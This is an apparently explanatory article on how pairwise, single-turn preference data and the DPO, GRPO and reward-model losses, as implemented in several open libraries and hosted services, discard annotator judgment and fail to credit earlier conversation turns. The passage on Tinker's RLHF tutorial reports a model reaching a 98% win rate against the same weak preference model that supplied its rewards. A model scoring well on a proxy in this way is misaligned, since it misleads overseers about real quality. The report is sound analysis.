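# What pairwise, single-turn preference data leaves out of alignment training

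## What a preference pair is and how training uses it

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a huge body of text written by people with all sorts of aims and skills. The trained model continues text fluently, but it can also produce text that nobody would want from an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Post-training, which follows this first stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant.

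Much post-training relies on human feedback. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on good example answers. They then collect judgments on answers the model has written, and use those judgments to train it further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The judgments are mostly comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A more fundamental reason for using them, which Lambert treats as central in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so preference data stands in for one.

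### The record

Each comparison becomes a preference pair, a record that holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a page from the manual of the open training library TRL, has about the smallest possible example:

```
{"prompt": "The sky is", "chosen": " blue.", "rejected": " green."}
```

OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers who tune its models, includes a more realistic record. The prompt is a question about how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen answer is a short forecast with a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The rejected answer is one sentence saying that the city is not particularly cold. The forecast may have been preferred for its temperatures or just for its length. The record doesn't include the reason, and the training program has only the three texts and their labels.

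The annotator can be a person or a model. Lambert reports that a strong model picks the winner in most of the popular datasets for this kind of training. Some datasets have no judging step. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one in the same family with 0.6 billion.

### From two scores to a probability

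To learn from such records, a training program needs a rule that connects the quality of two answers to the chance that an annotator picks one of them. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is a numerical score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, each is preferred with probability one half.

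The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give the same probability as −98.8 and −99.6, so two excellent answers can produce the same training signal as two terrible ones.

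In practice the scores come from a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its developers train it by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. For preference pairs the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), $\phi$ stands for the adjustable weights of the reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all records. The loss is small when the reward model gives the chosen answer a much higher score.

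Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance of the annotator's actual choice. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. Its slope is $-(1 - 0.69) = -0.31$ with respect to the chosen score and $+0.31$ with respect to the rejected score. Training moves against the slope, so it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally. If each score moved by exactly 0.31, the new scores would be 1.51 and 0.09, and the predicted probability would rise to about 81%. A real update changes the network's weights, which in turn changes the scores. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 31%, the loss 1.17 and the size of each slope 0.69, so the reward model learns more from pairs it gets wrong.

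Training on one preference pair alone would keep moving the two responses' scores apart, however slight the annotator's preference was, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. The main limit on the gap is contrary judgments elsewhere in the data.

Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that. Pukdee and colleagues proved that training then produces the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed preferences, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. They also found that the formula always fits when the chosen and rejected answers come independently from a "good" source and a "bad" source. The score then measures how much more likely the good source was than the bad one to write the answer. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used a similar recipe, in which a large model writes the chosen answers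 and a small model writes the rejected ones. If nobody filtered those pairs, they would contain no one's preferences, and a reward model trained on them would mostly learn to tell the large model's writing from the small model's, which may be a useful proxy for quality.

### Training without a separate reward model

Classic RLHF uses the finished reward model in a further round of training. The language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, produces answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize

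$$\mathbb{E}\,[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was after fine-tuning on examples. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's answer probabilities differ from the reference model's. $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

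Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the best possible policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the score in terms of probabilities:

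$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. When both answers share a prompt, it cancels. What is left, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, acts as an implicit score for each answer:

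$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit score is positive when training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative when training has made it less likely. Putting these scores into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

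Lambert says DPO made it easier to experiment with post-training, and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant.

Quite different models can have the same loss. In each row below, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the implicit scores differ by 0.8, so the loss is again 0.37. The entries are log-probabilities, so a number closer to zero means a more likely answer.

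| Case | Chosen answer, reference → trained | Rejected answer, reference → trained |
|---|---|---|
| A | −40 → −37 | −38 → −43 |
| B | −40 → −42 | −38 → −48 |
| C | −48 → −45 | −38 → −43 |

Case A is the desired outcome. In case B, which is common, the chosen answer has become less likely, and the loss is low only because the rejected answer's probability has fallen further. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes DPO as typically working by suppressing rejected answers rather than promoting chosen ones. Lambert adds that it is unclear where the freed probability goes, and that some may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

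In case C, the trained model is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace this to a reference model that favours the rejected answer too strongly, and argue that DPO matches RLHF only when the reference model is good enough. But with a true score gap of 0.8 and the same $\beta$, the ideal RLHF policy would also leave the rejected answer seven times as likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can end up favouring the rejected answer, but regard that as a correct trade-off between reward and drift. Under both methods, the annotator's verdict shifts the model's probabilities relative to the reference model, and the shift may be too small to reverse the model's ranking.

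DPO also scales the update from each pair, as the reward-model loss does, by how wrongly the implicit scores currently order the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this scaling. The scaling depends on the model's error, not on how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. In that sense, as Lambert observes, DPO gives every pair equal weight, even though richer labels than a binary choice are available.

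### GRPO, which needs no stored pair

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, starts from different data. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers (64 in their experiments), and a scoring function gives each answer a number $r_i$. Each answer then gets an advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. If two answers out of four are correct and score 1 while the other two score 0, the advantages are $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, again with an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. If all the answers score the same, their scores provide no training signal. According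 to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the dataset needs only a prompt column, and the scoring function must return one number per answer. That function might check a solution against a known result. It might also be a reward model trained on preference pairs, in which case the pairs still affect the result indirectly.

### What "single-turn" means

A turn is one message by the user or the model. In a single-turn comparison, the annotator judges two candidates for the next reply to the same conversation so far. The prompt may hold a dozen earlier messages, so a dataset of long conversations can still contain only single-turn comparisons. The documentation of PyTorch's preference datasets explicitly allows multiple turns in the prompt, provided that the chosen and rejected versions have the same prompt. OpenAI's guide calls its examples "one-turn conversations" and requires the compared messages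 to be the last from the assistant.

Suppose a model misunderstands a request in its second reply, and the user spends the next six messages trying to correct it. An annotator then compares two versions of the model's latest reply. The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of these two versions *given* everything before them. The earlier replies, including the misunderstanding, are part of the prompt $x$, so the update does not treat them as choices the model could have made differently.

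### Three places where information can go missing

The annotator of the San Francisco pair may have liked the temperatures, found the forecast a little wordy and thought the choice was close. None of this reaches the model, and it can be lost at three points.

If the screen offers only two buttons, the annotator can choose a response but can't report anything else about it. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Stanford's online textbook on learning from human preferences, lists several kinds of judgment that a pairwise question does not collect, including written comments, partial rankings and ratings on a scale.

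The training record may leave out a rating or comment that the annotator supplied, because the data schema (the fields a training program expects and the values each may take) has no field for it. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, includes separate results for aspects such as helpfulness and honesty. Hugging Face uses it as the example of a dataset that does not match the structure its trainers expect, and provides a script to convert it.

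A preference dataset can include a field that the loss never uses. Lambert prints the core of the DPO loss as a few lines of code, and the only inputs from a pair are four log-probabilities: the chosen and the rejected answer, each under the policy and the reference model. A column recording how close the choice was would go unused. By contrast, the reward-model trainer in a 2024 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* accepted an optional "margin" column and passed it into the loss, so the extra number could affect training.

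The remedies take different amounts of work. If the ratings survive in the original dataset, a new conversion script can restore them. If the data has a column that the current loss ignores, a revised loss can use it. If annotators were never asked the question, someone has to go back and ask them, because no software change can supply the missing answers.

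## What open libraries and hosted services accept

The software a developer picks partly determines how much of an annotator's judgment reaches the model. An open library is code that developers run themselves and can edit. A hosted service trains the model on the provider's machines from a file the customer uploads, in a format the customer can't change.

The table below compares seven libraries and services, including TRL, which was mentioned earlier. Torchtune is the PyTorch project's fine-tuning library. NeMo RL, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a library for reinforcement learning and related methods. *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes its preference format. Tinker is a training service from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It comes with an open collection of training code, the Tinker cookbook, and *tinker_cookbook.preference.Comparison* defines the cookbook's basic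 record. The other three are hosted services from OpenAI, Fireworks AI and Google. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* gives the rules for Google's service.

| Software and version | Maker | Answers used per record | What one answer may be | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, DPO trainer (development version after 1.10.0) | Hugging Face | 2 | One or more messages, including tool calls | Chosen, rejected |
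| NeMo RL 0.7.0, DPO | NVIDIA | 2, from a format that can list more | A single response | A rank for each answer |
| torchtune 0.5 | PyTorch | 2 | One or more turns, depending on the layout | Chosen, rejected |
| Tinker cookbook (no version number) | Thinking Machines Lab | 2 | A list of messages | A, B or tie |
| OpenAI DPO (ends January 2027) | OpenAI | 2 | The last assistant message | Preferred, non-preferred |
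| Gemini preference tuning (no version number) | Google Cloud | 2 | One model turn | Score of 1 or 0 |
| Fireworks DPO recipe (no version number) | Fireworks AI | 2 | The last turn | Preferred, non-preferred |

All seven train on two answers at a time. They differ more in how long an answer may be, so "pairwise" describes this software better than "single-turn" does. The table covers only preference training, and some of these libraries also have trainers that don't use pairs.

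### TRL's dataset types

In TRL, the program for each training method is a trainer, and each trainer expects a particular type of dataset. Hugging Face lists six types:

| Type | What a record holds | Trainers that take it |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | One text | SFT |
| Prompt-completion | A prompt and an answer to imitate | SFT, GKD |
| Preference | A prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer | DPO, Reward, CPO, ORPO, KTO, BCO |
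| Unpaired preference | A prompt, one answer and a true/false label | KTO, BCO |
| Stepwise supervision | A prompt, a list of steps and a true/false label for each step | PRM |
| Prompt-only | A prompt | GRPO, RLOO, Online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO |

SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary training on example answers. One more trainer, for the older reinforcement-learning method PPO, takes pre-tokenized text.

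The unpaired type suits a thumbs-up button, because a user approves of a single answer or doesn't, and nobody has to produce a second one for comparison. It can also record that two answers to a question are both good, by labeling each "true", which a preference pair can't do. BCO, one of the methods that use this type, trains a classifier to tell good answers from bad ones and uses the classifier's raw output as the score. In its simplest form, the loss for one answer with score $s$ is $-\log\sigma(s)$ if the label is true and $-\log\sigma(-s)$ if it is false. Adding 100 to every score would change this loss greatly but leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so single-answer labels carry some information about absolute quality.

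Converting preference pairs into single-answer labels doesn't show whether an annotator thought each answer was good unless the original labels recorded that. TRL has a function that splits each pair into two single-answer records and labels the chosen answer true and the rejected one false. If an annotator thought both answers were terrible and picked the less terrible one, that answer is still labelled true, as if the annotator had approved of it.

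Stepwise supervision gives more detail by labeling each step of an answer. Hugging Face's example asks which number is larger, 9.8 or 9.11, and breaks a wrong answer into four steps. The first two correctly give the fractional parts as 0.8 and 0.11 and are labeled "true". The third says that 0.11 is greater than 0.8, and the fourth concludes that 9.11 is larger. Both are labeled "false". These labels show where the reasoning went wrong, while a single label would show only that the answer was bad. The PRM trainer uses these records to train a process reward model, which scores steps instead of whole answers. Hugging Face gives only a plain-text version of this type, while the other five types also have a conversational version made of messages. TRL therefore has labels for steps within an answer but no ready-made type for labels on the turns of a conversation.

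Hugging Face marks TRL's KTO, BCO and PRM trainers as experimental. The other five trainers are SFT, DPO, Reward, GRPO and RLOO. A developer who uses only those five to train on a file of human judgments will almost certainly format the judgments as preference pairs.

TRL's conversion tools only convert data to types that hold less information, except when they switch between two layouts of the preference type. A developer can turn a preference pair into two unpaired records, or stepwise labels into unpaired ones. None of the tools produces stepwise labels from other types, because those types don't include judgments of individual steps.

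### Fifteen losses for the same two answers

The DPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library accepts fifteen values for `loss_type`, most of them formulas from the research literature, and developers can combine several with weights. One value, `sft`, uses only the chosen answer. The others use the chosen and rejected answers but no other information about the annotator's judgment.

The losses differ mainly in how they respond to the model's current scores. The default loss keeps widening the gap between the two answers' log-probability gains, in smaller and smaller steps. The `hinge` loss stops once the gap reaches $1/\beta$, which is 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the three DPO cases tabulated in the previous section the gap was 8, so training with `hinge` would widen each one slightly and then stop. The stopping point is the same for every pair, whether the annotator found the choice obvious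 or very close.

Another option, `robust`, is for data in which some of the labels are wrong. The developer estimates the probability $\varepsilon$ that a label points the wrong way, and the trainer uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss and $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ is the same loss with the answers swapped. If labels really do flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. Take the earlier example, with a score gap of 0.8, and suppose that one label in ten is wrong. The slope rises from 0.31 to about 0.44, because each correct label has to make up for the wrong ones. But $\varepsilon$ is one number for the whole training run. An annotator who was unsure about one pair has no way to say so.

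The `apo_zero` loss raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Hugging Face recommends it when the chosen answers are better than the model's own. The `apo_down` loss lowers the probability of both, but lowers it more for rejected answers, and is for models that already do better than the chosen answers. Picking between them requires knowing how good the chosen answers are in absolute terms. Preference pairs don't contain that information, so the developer has to get it elsewhere and then use one loss for every record.

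TRL implements simplified versions of EXO and SPPO because its trainer has two answer fields and no field for a probability. EXO in its full form uses more than two answers to each prompt, but TRL includes a pairwise variant. SPPO uses the probability that one answer beats another. TRL's version approximates this with a probability of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so a 6-to-4 split among ten annotators would look the same as a unanimous vote.

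### A ranked list with room for two

NeMo RL went further with its file format. An older version, which appears in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.dpo*, had the usual prompt, chosen response and rejected response. The newer format has a list of completions, each with a rank, where a lower number is better:

```
{"context": [...],
 "completions": [{"rank": 0, "completion": [...]},
                 {"rank": 1, "completion": [...]}]}
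```

A comment in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.data.datasets.preference_datasets.preference_dataset*, the documentation for the class that loads these files, says that more completions can be added if needed, so a file could hold a ranking of five answers. The DPO trainer couldn't use that ranking because it supports only two completions. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, for version 0.6.0, describes the same restriction and lists Bradley-Terry as the only type of reward model available. It describes both limits as current, which suggests that NVIDIA might lift them.

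NeMo RL also lets developers use their own dataset class without changing the library's code. This changes how records are loaded but not the loss, so someone with four ranked answers would still have to split them into pairs, six to cover every combination. A developer who wants to train on the ranking directly has to change the training code, which an open library makes possible.

Often the data contains no third answer to rank. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* describes a pipeline in which a language model judges two responses to each prompt. One comes from a model at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random, and the other from a model at a low temperature. The limit of two responses here comes from how the data is collected, so a better loss wouldn't help.

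### Whether an answer can be longer than one reply

The three hosted services only allow comparisons between final replies. Google Cloud accepts a multi-turn conversation as context, but it must end with a user message, and each of the two completions must be a single model turn. Fireworks AI also accepts earlier turns and always puts the compared outputs last. OpenAI's phrase "one-turn conversations" is less clear about context, but earlier assistant messages are probably allowed, since OpenAI requires the compared messages to be the last from the assistant.

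The OpenAI restriction will soon stop mattering because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. The platform no longer accepts new users, and existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

The DPO loss doesn't require an answer to be a single message, and TRL's DPO trainer already accepts some answers that contain several. Suppose a user asks a model to turn on the living room lights. The model calls a tool that controls the lights, the tool returns a confirmation that they are on, and the model tells the user. The chosen and rejected fields can each contain this whole sequence, so an annotator could compare the model's actions instead of only its closing sentences. One of the two sequences might, for example, have switched on the wrong lights.

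Torchtune 0.5 accepts multi-turn preference data in its main layout but not in a simpler one, because it reads the columns differently. In the main layout, the chosen and rejected columns hold whole conversations, which according to PyTorch share an opening prompt and continue with one or more turns by the user and the assistant. The simpler layout has a separate column for the prompt, and PyTorch supports only single-turn interactions there.

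In Tinker, each completion is a list of messages, though the documentation's examples have only one message per list. NeMo RL's completion field is also a list, but NVIDIA requires it to contain a single response for DPO. The single-response limit is therefore a rule in some software and only the usual practice in other software. Removing the limit doesn't produce more detailed labels. An annotator who compares two eight-message conversations still gives one verdict on the pair, and the record doesn't show which message decided it.

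### What happens to ties

In Google Cloud's preference datasets, each completion has a score, but it can only be 0 or 1, and every pair needs one of each. The format therefore can't record a rating from 1 to 5 or a tie between two equally good answers, although Google introduces it as a way to capture thumbs up and down, pairwise choices and scored feedback. In Google's example, a user asks "What is my favorite fruit?" The preferred answer is "Apple! Apple! Apple!" and the other is "Your favorite fruit is apple." The scores don't record why someone preferred the first answer or how strongly.

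Of the seven, only Tinker's documentation lists a tie as a possible label. The allowed values in Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker_cookbook.preference.LabeledComparison* are A, B and Tie. It is less clear how DPO training handles a tie. According to the lab's *Tutorial 403*, each labelled comparison becomes two training items, one chosen and one rejected, but the tutorial gives no rule for a comparison without a winner. The code would have to drop the tie, pick a side or treat it in some special way, and anyone with many ties in their data would need to check which before training.

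Tinker's preference model, a language model that reads two answers and replies with A, B or Tie, also allows ties. The code described in Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker_cookbook.preference.PreferenceModelFromChatRenderer* converts these replies to −1, 1 and 0. It also gives 0 to any reply it doesn't recognize, so ties and unrecognized replies get the same score.

Each record in HelpSteer3, one of NVIDIA's own preference datasets, has an overall preference score that is negative if the first response was better, positive if the second was better and zero for a tie. When the score is zero, NeMo RL 0.3.0 stores the first response as both the chosen and the rejected answer, and occasionally logs a warning that the better response is unknown (NVIDIA, *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, 2025).

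When the chosen and rejected answers are identical, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69, whatever probability the model assigns to the text. The update that would make the text more likely as the chosen answer cancels the one that would make it less likely as the rejected answer, so the model learns nothing from the tie, and the second response never enters training.

This is harmless if the DPO loss is the only one in use. NeMo RL also offers a loss for imitating the chosen response, and NVIDIA's example command for version 0.7.0 gives it a weight of 0.1. If a developer combined that setting with the old loader, the model would learn to imitate the first response in every tie, just because it came first.

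### Columns outside the schema

HelpSteer3 also shows how much a loader can discard when the overall score favors one response. NVIDIA counts 40,476 preference samples in the dataset. Each has a context, two responses, a domain, a language, an overall preference score, and a score and short explanation from each of up to three annotators. The 0.3.0 loader returns only the context, the chosen response and the rejected response, so the individual scores and explanations are dropped before the loss is computed. It checks only whether the overall score is above, below or equal to zero, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one produce identical records.

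NVIDIA collected the kind of detail that preference pairs leave out, then published a loader that removed it. The original dataset still contains that detail, so a developer could train on it with a new loader and a loss that uses the extra columns.

Hosted services can discard data as well. Fireworks AI's DPO recipe doesn't read the field for tool definitions, so it ignores any that a customer includes. The recipe also skips a whole pair if either answer, together with its conversation, exceeds the maximum length. This discards a complete human judgment, probably most often with long conversations.

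TRL and OpenAI do support some extra columns. TRL's DPO trainer can read a list of the tools available to the model, and images for models that accept them. OpenAI's format also has a place for tools. These columns describe the situation in which the model answered but add no information about the judgment. The optional margin column that TRL's reward-model trainer accepted in 2024 is a rare exception.

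### What GRPO trainers accept

GRPO needs only prompts and a function that scores the answers. TRL's GRPO trainer also passes the dataset's other columns to that function, which can use them in any way its author likes. A column might contain the correct answer to a math problem or a list of criteria for a good essay.

Scoring each answer separately removes several limits of pairwise data. A tie is two equal scores, a ranking of eight answers can become eight different scores, and several criteria can each contribute to an answer's total score.

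NeMo RL's version also extends beyond a single reply. Its GRPO datasets consist of chat messages and a task name, according to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*. The task name determines which environment the library uses. An environment is a program that receives the history so far and returns an updated state and a reward for the step. Developers can train on several environments at once. A developer could write one that simulates a user over ten turns and gives a reward after each.

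Choosing a reward is hard when no simple check exists. NeMo RL's ready-made option is a reward model, and NVIDIA's example configuration sets its type to Bradley-Terry. GRPO can compare many answers at once, but the scores then come from a model whose training data included no ties or reasons for the preferences.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 407*, which covers RLHF with Tinker, first trains a preference model on human choices between two answers. The language model then writes four answers to each prompt, and the preference model compares every pair in both orders, for a total of twelve comparisons. Each answer's reward depends on the share of comparisons it wins. This produces something like a ranking of the four answers, although no human ranked them.

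The tutorial reports a win rate that rises from about 45% to about 70% in 40 training steps, and to around 98% after about 200. But the code measures this win rate with the same preference model that supplied the rewards. That model's loss on held-out human choices levels off at about 0.55, which corresponds to a typical probability of 58% for the answer the human picked. Guessing at random between A and B would give a loss of 0.69. The 98% therefore shows that the language model learned to score very well with a preference model that predicts annotators' choices only modestly better than chance.

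## Which turn of a conversation deserves the credit

Suppose a user asks a model to plan a day in Rome for their parents and forgets to mention that the father uses a wheelchair. In one conversation, the model asks whether either parent has trouble walking. The user mentions the wheelchair, the model writes a step-free plan, and the user asks for a lunch stop, which the model adds. In another conversation, the model immediately writes a plan full of stairs. The user corrects it, the model writes a step-free plan, and the model adds a lunch stop when the user asks for one. The model replies three times in each conversation, and its last replies could be identical. Most users would prefer the first conversation, because the model asked a question before writing a plan.

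### Why comparing final replies can't reward the question

At the end of the first conversation, an annotator might compare two versions of the reply that adds lunch. The model's earlier question is then part of the prompt that both versions share, so the DPO loss doesn't contain $\pi_\theta(q \mid u)$, the probability that the model asks question $q$ after the user's request $u$. Training may still change that probability, because the same weights produce all of the model's replies, but the change wouldn't reflect anyone's judgment of the question.

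*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes training on only the last reply as the common way to use Anthropic HH, a dataset of multi-turn conversations. The original DPO experiments did the same. The earlier replies in each training conversation then come from some other model, but in use the model has to continue from its own. If it has only practiced responding after another model asked a good question, it may never ask that question itself.

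An annotator could instead compare the two first replies, since both follow the same request. This ordinary preference pair could reward the clarifying question, but the annotator would have to predict where each reply leads. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a chatbot should usually answer directly, and that an annotator can hardly tell whether a clarifying question is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next.

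A coding example from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, shows how judging replies one turn at a time can miss the better one. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One model reply contains complete code, with unrequested steps such as removing common words. The other asks what the user needs. A language model that scored the replies for helpfulness preferred the code, which looked more complete. A check for correct code gave both replies zero, since the first program was wrong and the second reply had no program. The question scored much higher only when Wu and colleagues simulated the next two or three rounds of conversation. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) also reports better question-answering performance from preferences that take the following exchange into account than from standard single-turn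 labels.

### How much models lose over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into parts and had a simulated user reveal one part per message. Across six kinds of task, models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the full instruction at once. The models often guessed at missing details early, attempted a final answer too soon and then relied on it too much, roughly as in the second Rome conversation. The tested models are now more than a year old, so the drop may be different today.

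A conversation can still be much better than a single attempt when the first message is incomplete. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models a vague description of a Python function and let them question a simulated user who had the correct code. GPT-4o solved 16.2% of the tasks without asking anything and 40.4% with up to ten rounds of conversation. Llama 3.1 8B solved 6.9% and 22.4%. Asking questions recovers some of the missing information, though probably less than a complete request would provide.

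Other measurements suggest that skill in single replies doesn't carry over fully to long exchanges. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Llama 3.1 70B with the much smaller Llama 3 8B over five replies. The larger model won 70.4% of the comparisons at the first reply but only 55.4% at the fifth. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, raising the limit from 10 tool calls to 40 and allowing longer responses. Before multi-turn reinforcement learning, this change raised the model's score only from 3% to 4%. After the training, it raised the score from 3% to 22%.

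### One label for a whole conversation

Some libraries, including TRL and torchtune, let a developer put the rest of each conversation in the chosen and rejected fields. An annotator could then mark the question-first conversation as chosen and the guess-first conversation as rejected. The loss would include the model's replies, including the question, from both conversations.

Let $a_t$ be the model's reply number $t$ and $h_t$ the history before it. The implicit score of a conversation $\tau$ is the sum over its replies:

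$$S_\theta(\tau) = \beta \sum_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma\big(S_\theta(\tau_w) - S_\theta(\tau_l)\big)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model is fixed, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma\big(S_\theta(\tau_l) - S_\theta(\tau_w)\big)}_{\text{outer weight}} \Big[\sum_{i \in \tau_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(i) - \sum_{j \in \tau_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(j)\Big]$$

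Here $i$ and $j$ run over the tokens the model wrote, and $\pi_\theta(i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given all the text before it. The outer weight is one number for the whole pair. At the start of training both scores are zero, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Every token the model wrote in the chosen conversation gets an upward push with weight 0.05, and every token it wrote in the rejected one gets a downward push with the same weight. A question that takes up 15 of the 600 tokens in the chosen replies accounts for 15 of the 600 upward terms.

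The updates still differ from token to token, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(i)$ is larger for tokens to which the model assigned low probability. That difference depends on those probabilities and would be the same if the annotator had chosen the conversation for its lunch suggestion.

The second reply in the guess-first conversation is a good step-free plan, but training makes it less likely because the conversation as a whole was rejected. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) identifies such error-free replies as a major source of noise in whole-conversation DPO. Training also makes the similar plan in the chosen conversation more likely, which may offset some of this, but the updates won't cancel exactly because the two plans follow different histories.

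GRPO has the same limitation when developers score only complete conversations. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the tokens in a conversation then share one advantage, so a good question and a bad follow-up get the same credit.

### Leaving the user's words out of the loss

A whole conversation also contains messages that the model didn't write. If the trainer treated them as part of the answer, the model would become more likely to write "my father uses a wheelchair" if that line came from the chosen conversation, and less likely if it came from the rejected one. Neither change would help it plan trips. It might also learn to predict fewer complaints from users without improving its own answers.

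Leaving the user's messages out of the loss is mathematically justified. The probability of a conversation is the product of the model's probabilities for its replies and the user's probabilities for the user's messages. The user's probabilities are the same whether the trained model or the reference model wrote the replies, so they cancel when we divide the conversation's probability under one model by its probability under the other. The language model's *predictions* of the user's messages can change during training, so they wouldn't cancel. Trainers therefore mask the user's tokens, which keeps them in the model's context but excludes them from the loss.

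In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve math problems by writing code and reading the output of a code interpreter. The main change in their multi-turn version of DPO was to mask that output. They labelled solutions by checking only the final answer. One 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH. Those scores are now mostly of historical interest, but masking remains standard, and Wang and Ammanabrolu also use it in reinforcement learning.

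### When the two histories differ

In ordinary DPO, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. The Rome conversations share only the first message. By the second reply, one history contains a question and the other a bad plan, so the constants need not cancel.

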